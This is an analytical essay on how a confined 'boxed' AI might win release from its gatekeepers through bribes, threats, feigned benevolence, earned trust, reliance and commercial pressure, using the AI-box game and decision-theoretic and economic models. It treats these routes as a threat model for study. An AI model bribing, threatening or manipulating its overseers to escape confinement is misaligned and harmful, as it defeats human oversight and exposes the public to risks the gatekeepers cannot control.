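# Offers, threats and earned trust: how a boxed AI might gain its release without winning an argument

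## What a boxed AI is and how it might influence its gatekeepers

A boxed AI is an artificial intelligence system that can affect the world only through what it tells its operators. It has no internet connection and controls no machinery. It produces text, and people read it and decide what to do. Researchers have proposed this confinement as a precaution for systems that might exceed human abilities before anyone knows how to check what goals they pursue.

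The boxed AI design that writers discuss most is the oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They see no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is the upper limit for machines. A system well above that level would have great power to steer the future, possibly toward flawed goals, and giving an AI good goals had turned out to be harder than people expected. An oracle would depend less on solving that problem, since its owners could use its knowledge without letting it act on its goals. Their paper, *Thinking inside the box*, reviews the available methods of control and finds considerable difficulties with them. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

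Containing an AI is difficult partly because its answers can affect what people do. An operator who reads a recipe for a new drug may make the drug, and one who reads a good case for plugging in the network cable may plug it in. Even if no software flaw or stray signal lets the system out, there is still a gatekeeper, meaning a person with the power to release the AI or widen its access. The gatekeeper could be a laboratory director or any engineer with the right password.

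Release means any grant of access beyond the box, from one new tool or connection up to full freedom. Operators usually grant access to computer systems a little at a time. They might let the AI run its own test programs, then months later let it read a live database, and eventually let it send messages that nobody checks beforehand. None of these steps looks much like setting an AI free, and a different person may approve each one. A gatekeeper who would refuse a request for freedom could still agree to every step leading to it.

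### The AI-box game

Much of the discussion of gatekeepers goes back to a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, devised in 2002. People kept asking him why an AI couldn't just be kept in sealed hardware. When he answered that a mind far better than a human one would persuade its keeper to release it, they said they could always refuse. He offered to settle the matter by playing the AI himself.

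Two people meet in a private chat channel, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They exchange nothing but text, for a period that they agree in advance and that lasts at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins by not giving in. Under the protocol that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including bad logic, dropping out of character and plain stubbornness. The AI player may lie and manipulate. He also supplies the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that here is one, and both then treat it as a working cure; if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper plays alone, without a committee or friends to consult, and has both the physical ability and the recognised right to let the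 AI out. (With lax enough security, Yudkowsky remarks, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he did not set out to test that.)

In July 2002 Yudkowsky announced the first two results on a mailing list, under the title *AI-Box Experiments*. Nathan Russell had played gatekeeper in March and would have received $10 if he had held out. David McFadzean had played in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped playing. In all, he won three of five games with only human intelligence.

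Almost nothing else about these games is public, because the rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. When a list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied on 9 July 2002, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He did not want readers to go over a transcript and conclude that they would have held out. The public evidence for a win is therefore the gatekeeper's own announcement. Yudkowsky had explained on 7 July that the gatekeeper has to send it personally. This gives some protection against a false claim by the AI player, but none against a gatekeeper who gave in for reasons that would not apply with a real AI, such as thinking that a reported escape would make people take the danger more seriously.

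Other people have played since, with mixed results and the same secrecy. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch (2024) describes being certain of winning, then losing after a session of well over two hours. Some readers replied that they had won easily as gatekeepers. One of them wondered whether gatekeepers who win as expected don't write up their games, in which case the published games would overstate how often the AI gets out. Another suggested that a trusted third party read the logs and tell the public only whether a bribe, or a wish to raise awareness of AI safety, had decided the game.

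Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. If the players reported honestly, the games refute the claim that no words could change the mind of someone firmly resolved not to change it. But they give no usable estimate of how often words would succeed. Five games are too few, and the five opponents were not a representative sample of likely gatekeepers. Yudkowsky played the first two because they could not imagine an AI persuading them, and the last three because the money tempted him.

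The rules also define winning narrowly, since only a deliberate decision to let the AI go counts. Yudkowsky's protocol gives two examples of outcomes that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose" but that don't count as a win. In one, the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device. In the other, he allows "input-only" internet access, which lets the AI send any web page request it likes, even though the text of a request can carry information out. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's report, describes a game that the AI player lost despite getting out several times by the definition of release used here. By the end, the gatekeeper had granted access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had released tiny robots of the AI's design into the atmosphere.

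### Why the game tests talk alone

Another rule bars the AI player from using real-world incentives. He cannot promise the gatekeeper $100 after the game, get someone else to promise it, or hire a gang to frighten the gatekeeper into submission. Inside the story he may promise or threaten anything, including, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". The only real money is the stake, and in Yudkowsky's games it always rewarded the gatekeeper for refusing.

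The gatekeeper in the game hears offers and threats but has no reason to care about them for his own sake, because nobody recovers if he accepts the cure for cancer and nothing happens to him if he defies a threat. Some readers guessed that Yudkowsky had won by threatening to destroy the world or by offering a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky answered that a gatekeeper would probably just keep saying no. He is surely right about an imaginary trillion dollars, but the game gives no direct evidence on whether a person would also turn down a real fortune, or a real cure for a dying child.

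The two defeats came when gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars if they released the AI, which is weak evidence that real incentives make people more resistant than role-play does. If so, real incentives to release the AI might make them less resistant. But Yudkowsky also won one game at those stakes, and he thought these later opponents were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the difference in results may not be due to money alone.

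The format also leaves out time and institutions. Nobody can build up a record of good behaviour in an evening, even if the players agree to pretend a week has passed, and the gatekeeper has no employer under financial pressure. The game comes close to isolating one means of influence, conversation with one person who gains nothing real by giving in.

### Persuasion in two senses, and the idea of a ceiling

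People who argue about whether an AI could "persuade" its way out often mean different things by the word. In the narrow sense, persuasion means using argument to change what a gatekeeper believes about whether release is safe or right. In the broad sense, it means using words of any kind, including offers and threats, to get a person to act. A commenter on the online post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* uses the broad sense when he calls blackmail and bribery the most effective forms of persuasion. He points out that the speaker only has to convince the target that the bribe or blackmail is real, not that the act is good. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks release would be reckless but grants it in exchange for a treatment that will save her son. The AI has persuaded her in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, since she still thinks release is reckless.

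The distinction matters because many people take comfort in a persuasion ceiling, a supposed limit on how far words can move people, however intelligent the speaker. A commenter on *Levels of superpersuasion*, another online essay, gives a reason to expect one. An AI could no doubt convince you in five minutes that two and two make four, but it does not follow that it could convince you to kill your grandmother. The commenter argues that superior intelligence cannot always make up for limits on a system's resources and abilities, and compares such a system to a chess program far above human strength that loses to a mediocre player because it may use only half its pieces. A boxed AI is limited in a similar way because it has only text to work with.

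Yudkowsky would reply that a person who cannot think of an argument that would convince him has learned only that he failed to find one. This is a fair point against anyone who infers from introspection that persuasion has a limit. It doesn't show that persuasion has no limit, since the person may have failed to find a convincing argument because none exists.

Let p(s) be the probability that a given gatekeeper gives in after a conversation of fixed length with a speaker of skill s. There is a ceiling if p(s) never rises above some value c, less than 1, however large s becomes. The overall risk then depends on how large c is and how many conversations take place. If c is 1 in 100 and a hundred gatekeepers each hold one conversation with an AI that reaches the ceiling, the chance that at least one of them gives in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming their decisions are independent.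 Real gatekeepers would not be independent, because they share training and warn one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but a low ceiling on each conversation can still leave a good deal of risk.

Researchers have measured persuasion, but on milder outcomes than release. Bocconi University's account of research on single political messages refers to a "ceiling", whereas Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text. Neither result determines c for a gatekeeper who knows what is at stake.

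### Four other routes

Even if there is a low limit to how persuasive an AI's arguments can be, a boxed AI has at least four possible routes to release that don't depend on winning the argument.

An offer is a promise of something the gatekeeper wants in return for release. The AI might tell a hospital researcher that it has worked out a treatment for her disease and will hand it over once it has a network connection. An oracle that knew enough, the argument goes, could offer people almost anything they want. Whether an offer works depends largely on its credibility, which is how strongly the gatekeeper believes the AI would do what it says.

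Credibility matters just as much for a threat, which is a declared intention to cause harm if the gatekeeper refuses. An AI might tell an operator that someone will eventually release it, and that it will then ruin whoever kept it boxed. The operator has to judge whether the AI could carry out the threat and whether it would bother to once free.

Earned trust is a willingness to grant access because of a record of accurate and harmless behaviour. For example, an engineer might copy an AI's corrections into a power company's control software by hand for three years, never find a mistake, and then let the AI enter them directly. The AI has not asked for anything, and she may be right about its record. A related condition is reliance, in which people depend on a system's output whether or not they trust its aims. By then, the company might have no staff left who could do the work without the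 AI.

Owners can release a boxed AI for commercial reasons, without the AI doing anything more than being useful. For example, a firm that sells an assistant for drafting emails might connect it to the internet so that it can also send them, because customers will pay more for that. A commenter on Datawitch's report thought the original picture of a carefully guarded prototype was a little silly, since a company with research costs to recover would connect its AI to the internet first of all.

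An AI could use several of these routes at once, and a gatekeeper might not be able to say afterwards which of them had influenced her. The routes also differ in how much they depend on words. An offer or a threat still has to reach the gatekeeper as text and be believed, so a ceiling on persuasion in the broad sense might apply to it. Trust built on years of correct answers depends little on eloquence, and pressure to meet a sales target doesn't depend on it at all. Even if argument has a limit, it is unclear how much of the risk that limit removes.

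## The view that a limit on persuasion leaves other ways out

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that an oracle could win over its operators with offers as well as arguments. An oracle far more capable than the people running it, they wrote, "can literally offer us the world". To some operators that might mean money or power. An altruist who wanted neither could still be tempted by the offer of a world without disease. They also thought rivalry among the operators would make all of them easier to influence.

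Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence alongside social manipulation as ways an oracle might gain its release. They add that an oracle's answers to ordinary questions could subtly change the world in ways that lead to its release, without the oracle requesting anything. They admit that the risk is hard to model because nobody knows how powerful such systems will become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions operators would take.

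They therefore assume the worst. In their model the oracle picks one answer from a set, at least one answer in the set leads to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle picks that answer, whether it contains an argument or a bribe. Since Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that such an answer exists, the model is no evidence that a bribe would work. Neither of their two remedies relies on people being hard to influence. The first is an oracle that earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system later checks it against events. Whenever people do read an answer, the operators have already switched the oracle off with a reward of zero, so it has nothing to gain by bribing them. The second is an oracle that may choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. If the list is "yes" and "no",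 the oracle can't describe a bribe.

### When a gatekeeper releases an AI she thinks is dangerous

This view's central claim is that a gatekeeper can release an AI while still believing it is dangerous, and a simple decision rule shows how.

Let B be the value to her of the promised reward, and p her credence, or degree of belief, that release will bring it. Let T be the harm that the AI threatens, and h her credence that refusal will bring it. Finally, let L be her own loss if release goes badly, and d her credence that it will. If she releases the AI, she expects pB − dL. If she refuses, she expects −hT. She does better by releasing it when

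pB + hT > dL.

Suppose the gatekeeper thinks release has a 50% chance of going badly (d = 0.5), and that a bad outcome would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Her expected loss from release is $500,000. The AI makes no threat, but it offers her something worth $2,000,000, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance (p) that it will keep its word. The offer is worth $600,000 to her, so she releases the AI, even though her estimate of the danger is still 0.5. She would have refused only if p had been 0.25 or lower.

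An offer acts on pB and a threat on hT. Persuasion in the narrow sense, feigned benevolence and earned trust all act on d, although a good record can lower d without any argument. Reliance works rather like a threat that nobody has made, since an operator who refuses wider access goes without help they need. Commercial incentives raise B, and because customers pay the reward, p depends on the market rather than on the AI's honesty.

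A ceiling on argument limits only how far argument can lower d. In the example, the gatekeeper would let the AI out even if nothing it said moved d from 0.5. An offer and a good record can also work together when neither would be enough alone. If the reward were worth 1,000,000, the offer would be worth 300,000 to her and she would refuse. Three years of faultless answers might then lower d to 0.25 and her expected loss to 250,000, and she would accept the same offer.

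None of this establishes how large p and h are. The value of p may be tiny because, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues, honour is a human emotion that an AI need not share, and h may be tiny because a boxed AI has no obvious means of hurting anyone.

Economists have studied nearly the same rule in politics. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that can both bribe and threaten a public official. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. The official gives in when the bribe plus the threatened punishment at least equals the burden of giving in, which may come from a bad conscience, the effort of keeping the deal secret or the chance of getting caught. She is certain that the group will deliver both, which means setting p and h to 1 in the gatekeeper's rule. The model also allows for officials who cannot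 accept at any price.

In the model, threats make bribes cheaper, because the group has to compensate the official only for the part of her loss from complying that the threat doesn't offset. The same applies to the AI's offer to the gatekeeper. With p = 0.3 and no threat, the AI has to promise her a little over 1,670,000. If she also faces a threat for which hT is 200,000, anything over 1,000,000 is enough. The group in the model offers no more than it has to, so the official ends up exactly as badly off as if she had refused and been punished, and worse off than if the group had never approached her.

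People do sometimes give in to threats. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened kidnapping and assassination. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. A mayor could resign without agreeing with the guerrillas about anything. Still, about half of the mayors had not resigned, even though the guerrillas could plainly carry out their threats.

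*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a much milder case, in which offers played a larger part. In 2025 its author opened a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, and invited traders to try anything short of crime to make him settle it as YES. He promised to try very hard to settle it as NO, and afterwards put his initial odds of doing so at 80 per cent. When some traders threatened him with bad ratings, he announced that he would not negotiate. At the end of the month he settled on YES, after about $4,000 in pledges to charity and a campaign of daily messages from one trader who had a side bet with his son. The author estimated that people might have given about half of the money anyway. A commenter objected that the episode showed only that his price was low. That seems fair, and the stakes were trivial, but the pledges did help move him to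 do what he had set out not to do.

The decision rule leaves out losses that the gatekeeper would suffer from releasing the AI, whatever it did afterwards. If the gatekeeper in the first example were certain to lose her job, and valued it at more than 100,000, she would refuse the offer. A laboratory might therefore pay its gatekeepers very well, so that they had more to lose. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that higher pay made politicians more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but also exposed them to more criminal violence. Criminals seem to use threats where bribes no longer work. An AI that could not tempt a gatekeeper might likewise threaten her, if it had something to threaten her with.

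### Her loss and everyone else's

L is the gatekeeper's own loss, and society's may be far larger. Suppose that a bad release would also inflict a loss of L on each of a million other people. In the first example, their total expected loss is about 500 billion, while her expected gain is 600,000. She still releases the AI, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning, because under the rule, other people's losses count only as far as she cares about them. Once a disaster is bad enough to kill her and everyone she loves, making it worse for strangers may add nothing to L.

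Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, finds a similar gap in decisions about when to switch on a superintelligent system. Waiting gives people time to make the system safer but leaves them exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war, that the system might protect them from. The best time to switch it on is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch has slowed to match the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers. If the danger from the system falls by 10 per cent a year and the other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, that point comes when the danger from the system is down to about 1 per cent.

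Binder observes that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Their own yearly risk is also higher, since a war could destroy one country and spare the species. Under the same condition, a government that put its own risk at 1 per cent a year would rationally accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent, nine times the level that is best for humanity. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique may increase the overall danger. If a technique cut the risk of launching from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, a government that would have waited at 15 would now go ahead, although humanity would do better if it kept waiting. A gatekeeper could respond in the same way to a safety measure that lowered d.

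If the reward is a much longer life, a self-interested gatekeeper could accept an extraordinary amount of danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a deliberately simple model that counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

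(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The gatekeeper's rule gives the same figure. Her loss L is the 40 years she would otherwise have had, and the reward B is the extra 1,360 years. In Bostrom's model she gets the reward whenever the launch doesn't kill her, so p = 1 − d, and with no threat pB exceeds dL whenever d is below 97 per cent. If she doubts that the AI would keep its promise, p is lower, but at d = 0.9 pB still exceeds dL as long as p is above about 2.6 per cent.

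These numbers depend heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20, a case Bostrom also considers, the limit would fall to a third. His models that give less weight to distant years generally favour a longer wait before launching. He is also asking when society should launch superintelligence, not what one person would accept as a bribe. Everyone alive shares the benefit in his model, so the losses it leaves out are those of people not yet born. In a private bargain, the gatekeeper might get a treatment for her son while billions of people bore the risk and got nothing.

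Choosing gatekeepers who care about everyone should work against a private reward, because it raises L and leaves B unchanged. It works much less well against the offer of a world without disease. Suppose a disaster and a cure would each affect N people just as they would affect the gatekeeper, and she counts everyone equally. Then both sides of the inequality are multiplied by N, so her choice doesn't change. The 2012 point about altruists is therefore a strong one. Altruism would make her more cautious only if the harm affected more people than the benefit, for example because she gave weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent.

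### Finding the few who would agree

So far we have assumed a single gatekeeper. If there are several and any of them can open the box alone, the outcome depends on the most willing one, even if the average gatekeeper would refuse.

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies this argument to a whole country. An AI that wanted power could pick a number of ambitious people, help each of them, and put more effort into those who made progress, without having to persuade everyone. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over nations with only human abilities, so the essay argues that an AI could do it by being slightly more persuasive than people are. It answers the objection that these men were lucky by arguing that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could wait too. According to the essay, willing people would also be easy to find, since some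 chatbot users have already damaged their own lives for a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. The heads of AI companies are another target, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they helped to build.

The essay began as an answer to a friend who thinks that societies push back. The friend sees something like an efficient market for power. People notice strange events and adapt, whereas software can be working normally one minute and under an attacker's control the next. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a small-scale example of this pushback. The harder some traders pressed its author to settle on YES, the harder others worked to keep him at NO, and he concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic". A commenter pointed out that peer pressure does the reverse, since each person who urges you to drink makes it easier for the next one to join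 in.

Pushback has sometimes failed, since revolutions have happened and some dictators have held power until they died. But a list of successful dictators is a poor guide to the odds because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The essay's author accepts that most would-be dictators fail and relies on the AI being able to back many candidates at once. That may be reasonable for a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people, but a boxed AI talks only to its operators, who can switch it off.

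Suppose that 20 people can each release the AI, and that each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of accepting its offer. If the AI can approach them one after another and refusals have no consequences, the chance that somebody accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Now suppose that nine out of ten of those who refuse report the offer, and that the laboratory shuts the system down at the first report. The chance of release falls to about 11 per cent. Adding more gatekeepers hardly changes it, because the first approach usually ends in either release or shutdown. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the argument from a few willing people depends less on the number of gatekeepers than on whether a failed attempt has consequences.

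People are likely to report an AI that makes an open offer, but much less likely to report one that feigns benevolence, because a helpful answer gives them nothing to report. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a case in between, where several talented people become attached to a likeable but not necessarily very clever AI. They start working together on its behalf, perhaps without its asking, and trust one another because they all trust it. The commenter thinks that even five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a good deal this way, but concedes that young professionals with the most useful skills seem unusually resistant to getting attached to chatbots.

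Rivalry can also stop people from reporting an offer. Suppose the gatekeeper in the first example thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will release the AI if she doesn't. Her refusal would then prevent only half of the expected loss, so the offer has to outweigh only 250,000. At p = 0.3, a reward of about 830,000 is enough, half of what it would take if she were the only gatekeeper. If only the person who opens the box gets the reward, she and her colleague each have a reason to act before the other does. Companies racing one another to sell AI systems may face a similar temptation, even if no AI has offered them anything.

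## The view that offers and threats are persuasion too, or too weak to matter

Some people count bribery and blackmail as forms of persuasion, not as separate ways out of the box. Others argue that a promise from inside a box is only words, so any limit on words should apply to it. Still others argue that a boxed AI has nothing to bribe or threaten anyone with.

### What people mean by superpersuasion

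"Superpersuasion" usually means the ability to persuade far better than any human, but people disagree about what counts as persuading. In a comment on Mowshowitz (2026), *The Three AI Pills*, a reader wrote that for a year and a half they had thought the idea made no sense unless it meant hypnosis or drugs. A friend then pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception counted too. The reader had been "thinking about just talking talking", and now considers the word accurate but self-defeating, because most people understand it more narrowly than technical readers do.

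The same reader had also taken "super" to mean unlimited, like the Jedi mind trick in *Star Wars*. The economist Bryan Caplan seems to be answering such a claim when he says no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but a person whom no ten words could drive to suicide might still unlock a door for a million pounds.

Some believers in superpersuasion mean persuasion by talk alone. Another commenter argued that salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each win over some listeners just by talking, so an AI that combined all their abilities could win over most people. Mowshowitz can't see why advanced AIs would remain unpersuasive, even if they used only familiar techniques. He adds that if an AI needed a human presence, it could tell a person what to say through an earpiece. A boxed AI would first have to persuade someone to wear the earpiece.

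Researchers don't agree on what counts as persuasion either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, which seems to include a bribe. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) divides persuasion into 42 strategies, including threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) instead treats persuasion, coercion and exploitation as separate kinds of influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also separates rational persuasion from coercion, but presents its categories as useful distinctions rather than a final classification. Clark used "superpersuasion" in a headline about experiments on conversation.

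The economist Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives (for instance with payments or a threat of violence), making the action easier, and giving them information. He calls only the last persuasion. Adam Smith took the opposite view in a March 1763 lecture, quoted from a student's notes in Liberty Matters' *Practicing Oratory on Others*. Smith said that a man who offers a shilling is "in reality offering an argument", since he is showing the other person that agreeing is in that person's interest.

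If Smith is right, persuasion is hard to distinguish from trade. One forum commenter suggests that a persuader gives nothing in return, then hesitates, because useful information is presumably worth something. This matters for an oracle, which has only information to trade. The difference may be whether the speaker makes the benefit conditional on the listener's agreement. An AI that says its bridge design is sound is arguing, while one that will hand over the design only in return for a network connection is trading. A gatekeeper might still be unsure whether an AI is making a prediction or an offer when it says it could save many lives with access to hospital records.

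If a laboratory announces that no AI could persuade its staff to open the box, we need to know whether "persuade" covers offers, such as a cure for a disease, as well as arguments. Defining the word would clarify the claim, but it can't establish what the staff would do. Suppose tests showed that argument alone never wins over more than 2 gatekeepers in 100. Even if we called this a 2 per cent ceiling on persuasion, we would not know how many gatekeepers would take a bribe.

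The commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* who counted blackmail and bribery as persuasion concluded that AI will obviously become far better at it than humans, since it can find out everyone's secrets, fears and desires. That conclusion holds only if the AI can look people up and has something to offer them, and defining persuasion broadly doesn't give it either of these.

The post asks whether the AI or the cash deserves the credit if somebody gives an AI $10,000 and it bribes the author. It suggests measuring how much persuasion an AI achieves per dollar. This would be a sensible way to compare AI systems, but a laboratory would have little reason to care about the measure if its gatekeeper had just taken the bribe.

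Distinguishing information from payment also matters in practice, because someone who can use both can achieve more than someone who can only inform. In an example from *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025), a manager wants an employee to choose one project over another, and only he knows which suits her better. She thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that it is the one he wants. Her agreement is worth 2.5 to him. If he can only choose what to tell her, he can expect at most 0.625. If he can only pay her, he has to pay 2 and keeps 0.5. With both, he can expect 0.75. Half of the time he tells her, truthfully, that the other project suits her better. Otherwise he says nothing, which raises her estimate for his project to 1 in 3, and a bonus of 1 is then enough to get her agreement.

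In a version with two rounds, Luo finds that the manager's counterpart pays in the first round only if he has also promised to reveal everything in the second. He turns to money once more information would no longer help. An AI that followed the same pattern would start making offers when its arguments ran out, which is the point at which people had hoped a persuasion ceiling would protect them. It might start sooner, because a boxed AI gives up nothing by making a promise, whereas Luo's manager has to pay. But the gatekeeper also has reason to doubt a promise that the AI gives up nothing to make.

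### Why offers and threats depend on belief

A person offering a bribe can show the cash, but a boxed AI can only promise payment in text. Any limit on what words can make people believe would therefore apply to the AI's offer, and also to a threat to do something after release. This is a better argument than the one about definitions because it accepts that a bribe is different from an argument and still gives a reason why both might fail.

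Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, says the central puzzle of persuasion is why anyone would listen to a speaker they know is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour. A gatekeeper has the same problem when an AI makes her a promise. An AI that meant to break its word would make the same promise as an honest one, so the promise doesn't help her tell them apart.

Kamenica's review gives a general result that makes the limit more precise. If a listener reasons correctly and understands how the speaker chooses what to say, the beliefs she might hold afterwards must average out to the belief she started with. Some messages can raise her confidence only if others would lower it. Let p₀ be the gatekeeper's credence before the conversation that the AI will keep its word, and let p* be the credence at which she would accept its offer. Since no credence can be below zero,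 the chance that the conversation brings her to p* or higher is at most

p₀ / p*.

In the earlier example, the gatekeeper needed a credence of just over 0.25 to accept an offer worth $2,000,000. If she starts at 0.05, the chance that talk alone gets her there is at most 20 per cent, because a higher chance would raise her average credence above 0.05. This ceiling on persuasion applies to a listener of this kind however intelligent the speaker is.

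Real gatekeepers may not always allow for the speaker's motives. People often fall for scams, which would rarely happen if they always did. The result also protects the gatekeeper only if she starts with a sensible estimate of how likely the AI is to keep its promises. If she starts at 0.4, she will accept the offer as soon as she reads it.

A strict limit on how much the gatekeeper believes an offer need not stop her from acting on it, because the AI can promise more. Suppose no words could raise her credence in the offer above 0.05. By the decision rule, a reward worth more than $10,000,000 to her would still outweigh her expected loss of $500,000.

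One reply is that larger promises are usually harder to believe. If doubling the reward halves the gatekeeper's credence that she will receive it, the offer is worth the same to her as before. But her credence might fall more slowly, particularly if the AI has already solved problems that she thought impossible.

The limit on how far words can change a person's beliefs can also differ from one belief to another. A researcher might never accept that releasing an AI is safe, yet readily accept that it can solve her next problem after it has solved forty others. What an AI can achieve with offers is still limited by what words can do, but that limit may be higher than the one on arguments for release.

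The argument also fails for goods that the gatekeeper can check for herself. If the AI gives her the factors of a large number, she can multiply them, and if it gives her a program, she can run it, without relying on the AI's word. But once she has the whole program, she doesn't need to release the AI to get it. If the AI keeps part of it back, the part she has checked is evidence that it can supply the rest, but not that it will. Some of the most tempting goods, such as new drugs, usually take years to check. Checking helps most in small bargains, such as one finished answer in return for one new tool, because the AI can deliver first and has little to lose if she backs out.

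The other exception is harm the AI can do from inside the box by withholding its answers. An engineer doesn't have to believe a threat when she can see that the system has stopped answering.

### What a boxed AI has to give

*Levels of superpersuasion* gives another reason to think that a boxed AI's offers would be weak. It argues that much human persuasion is a kind of exchange, in which you give people what they want to get what you want. A mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a cool car, an employer can offer money and a senior position, and someone you meet in a bar can offer romance. Intelligence alone provides none of these, so if most influence works this way, an AI with nothing to give may not get very far, however well it writes.

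This argument concedes a good deal to the other side. If a boxed AI would gain its release mostly through exchange, its chances depend on whether it really has nothing to give. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* asks readers what passwords they might give up for a credible offer of a million dollars in cryptocurrency, and says it makes no real difference whether a human or an AI makes the offer. But a boxed AI would have trouble making such an offer credible, since it has no account to pay from.

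*Levels of superpersuasion* also points out that the listener can leave. Its author would send flowers on Mother's Day because a mother asked, but not because Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, did. A mother who got no flowers would be sad the next time they met, whereas the author could close the laptop if Claude became abusive. People also don't easily forget what they are talking to. Early cinema audiences crouched in their seats at a grainy film of an approaching train, but better films never made people run for the exits, because they knew they were watching a film.

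This seems right about nagging and guilt, but less so about offers. A real gatekeeper can walk out, which Yudkowsky's rules did not allow, but she will still remember what the AI offered her. If it was a treatment for her son, she may think about it all evening. And if her job is to question the AI, she has to talk to it again the next morning.

The essay's best evidence comes from prisons. Prison security is imperfect and prisoners are presumably about as clever as their guards, yet they generally can't talk their way out. The author concludes that it is not too hard to keep a human-level intelligence in a box if people really try. The comparison is in one way stronger than the essay makes it, because some prisoners have more to offer or threaten with than a boxed AI would. They have money and friends outside who can pay a guard or follow him home, and they may see the same guards every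 day for years. A boxed AI has no friends outside and may have no money. If prisoners rarely get out even with these advantages, a human-level AI with fewer of them should find it harder.

Even so, guards sometimes smuggle in phones, and giving a boxed AI a phone would count as release under the definition used here. Prisons can also tolerate an occasional escape, because the police can usually find one missing person. The essay's author has some sympathy with the reply that an AI needs to succeed only once.

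A bigger difference is that a guard can ignore everything a prisoner tells him and lose very little, while a laboratory that ignored everything its oracle told it would have no use for the oracle. The comparison also covers only human-level intelligence. A system well above human ability might be able to offer a guard the cure for a disease that nobody else could treat, which no prisoner has ever been able to do.

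Some people already get things they want from text alone. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* finds elements of romantic love, religious awe, adventure and a feeling of intellectual superiority in the most deluded chatbot users' relationships with their chatbots. These users don't have to trust a promise, because they already have these feelings. But the essay accepts that they are probably more mentally ill than average, and a laboratory can choose its gatekeepers.

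One commenter on the essay thinks that persuasion is mainly working out what a person wants and wants to avoid, and that an AI could do this by testing arguments on a simulation of that person. Another replies that this leaves out too much, because Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as talk. This commenter adds that words that work when a big, frightening man says them may not work when people believe an AI is saying them.

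*Levels of superpersuasion* disputes the claim that an AI has nothing to give. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use its intelligence to get people what they want, whether or not they are vulnerable. The author writes that many people already seem to run their lives by Claude, and that if an AI ran a company or a government much better than a human could, it would gain a great deal of power without being especially good at persuasion.

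A boxed AI could run a company only by giving advice that other people carried out. An owner who doubled her profits by following the advice would already have the money, so she would not have to believe any promise. But she would have made it with the AI still in its box, so the profits alone would give her no reason to release it. She would have a reason if she expected wider access to raise profits further, or if she could no longer run the company without the AI and it worked better with wider access.

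## The view that the danger is reliance on a competent adviser

The owner of that company can come to depend on her AI without anyone arguing her into it. She follows its advice because it keeps turning out well, and after a few years she would lose money by ignoring it. On a third view, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it serves, would gain most of its influence this way, without unusual skill with words.

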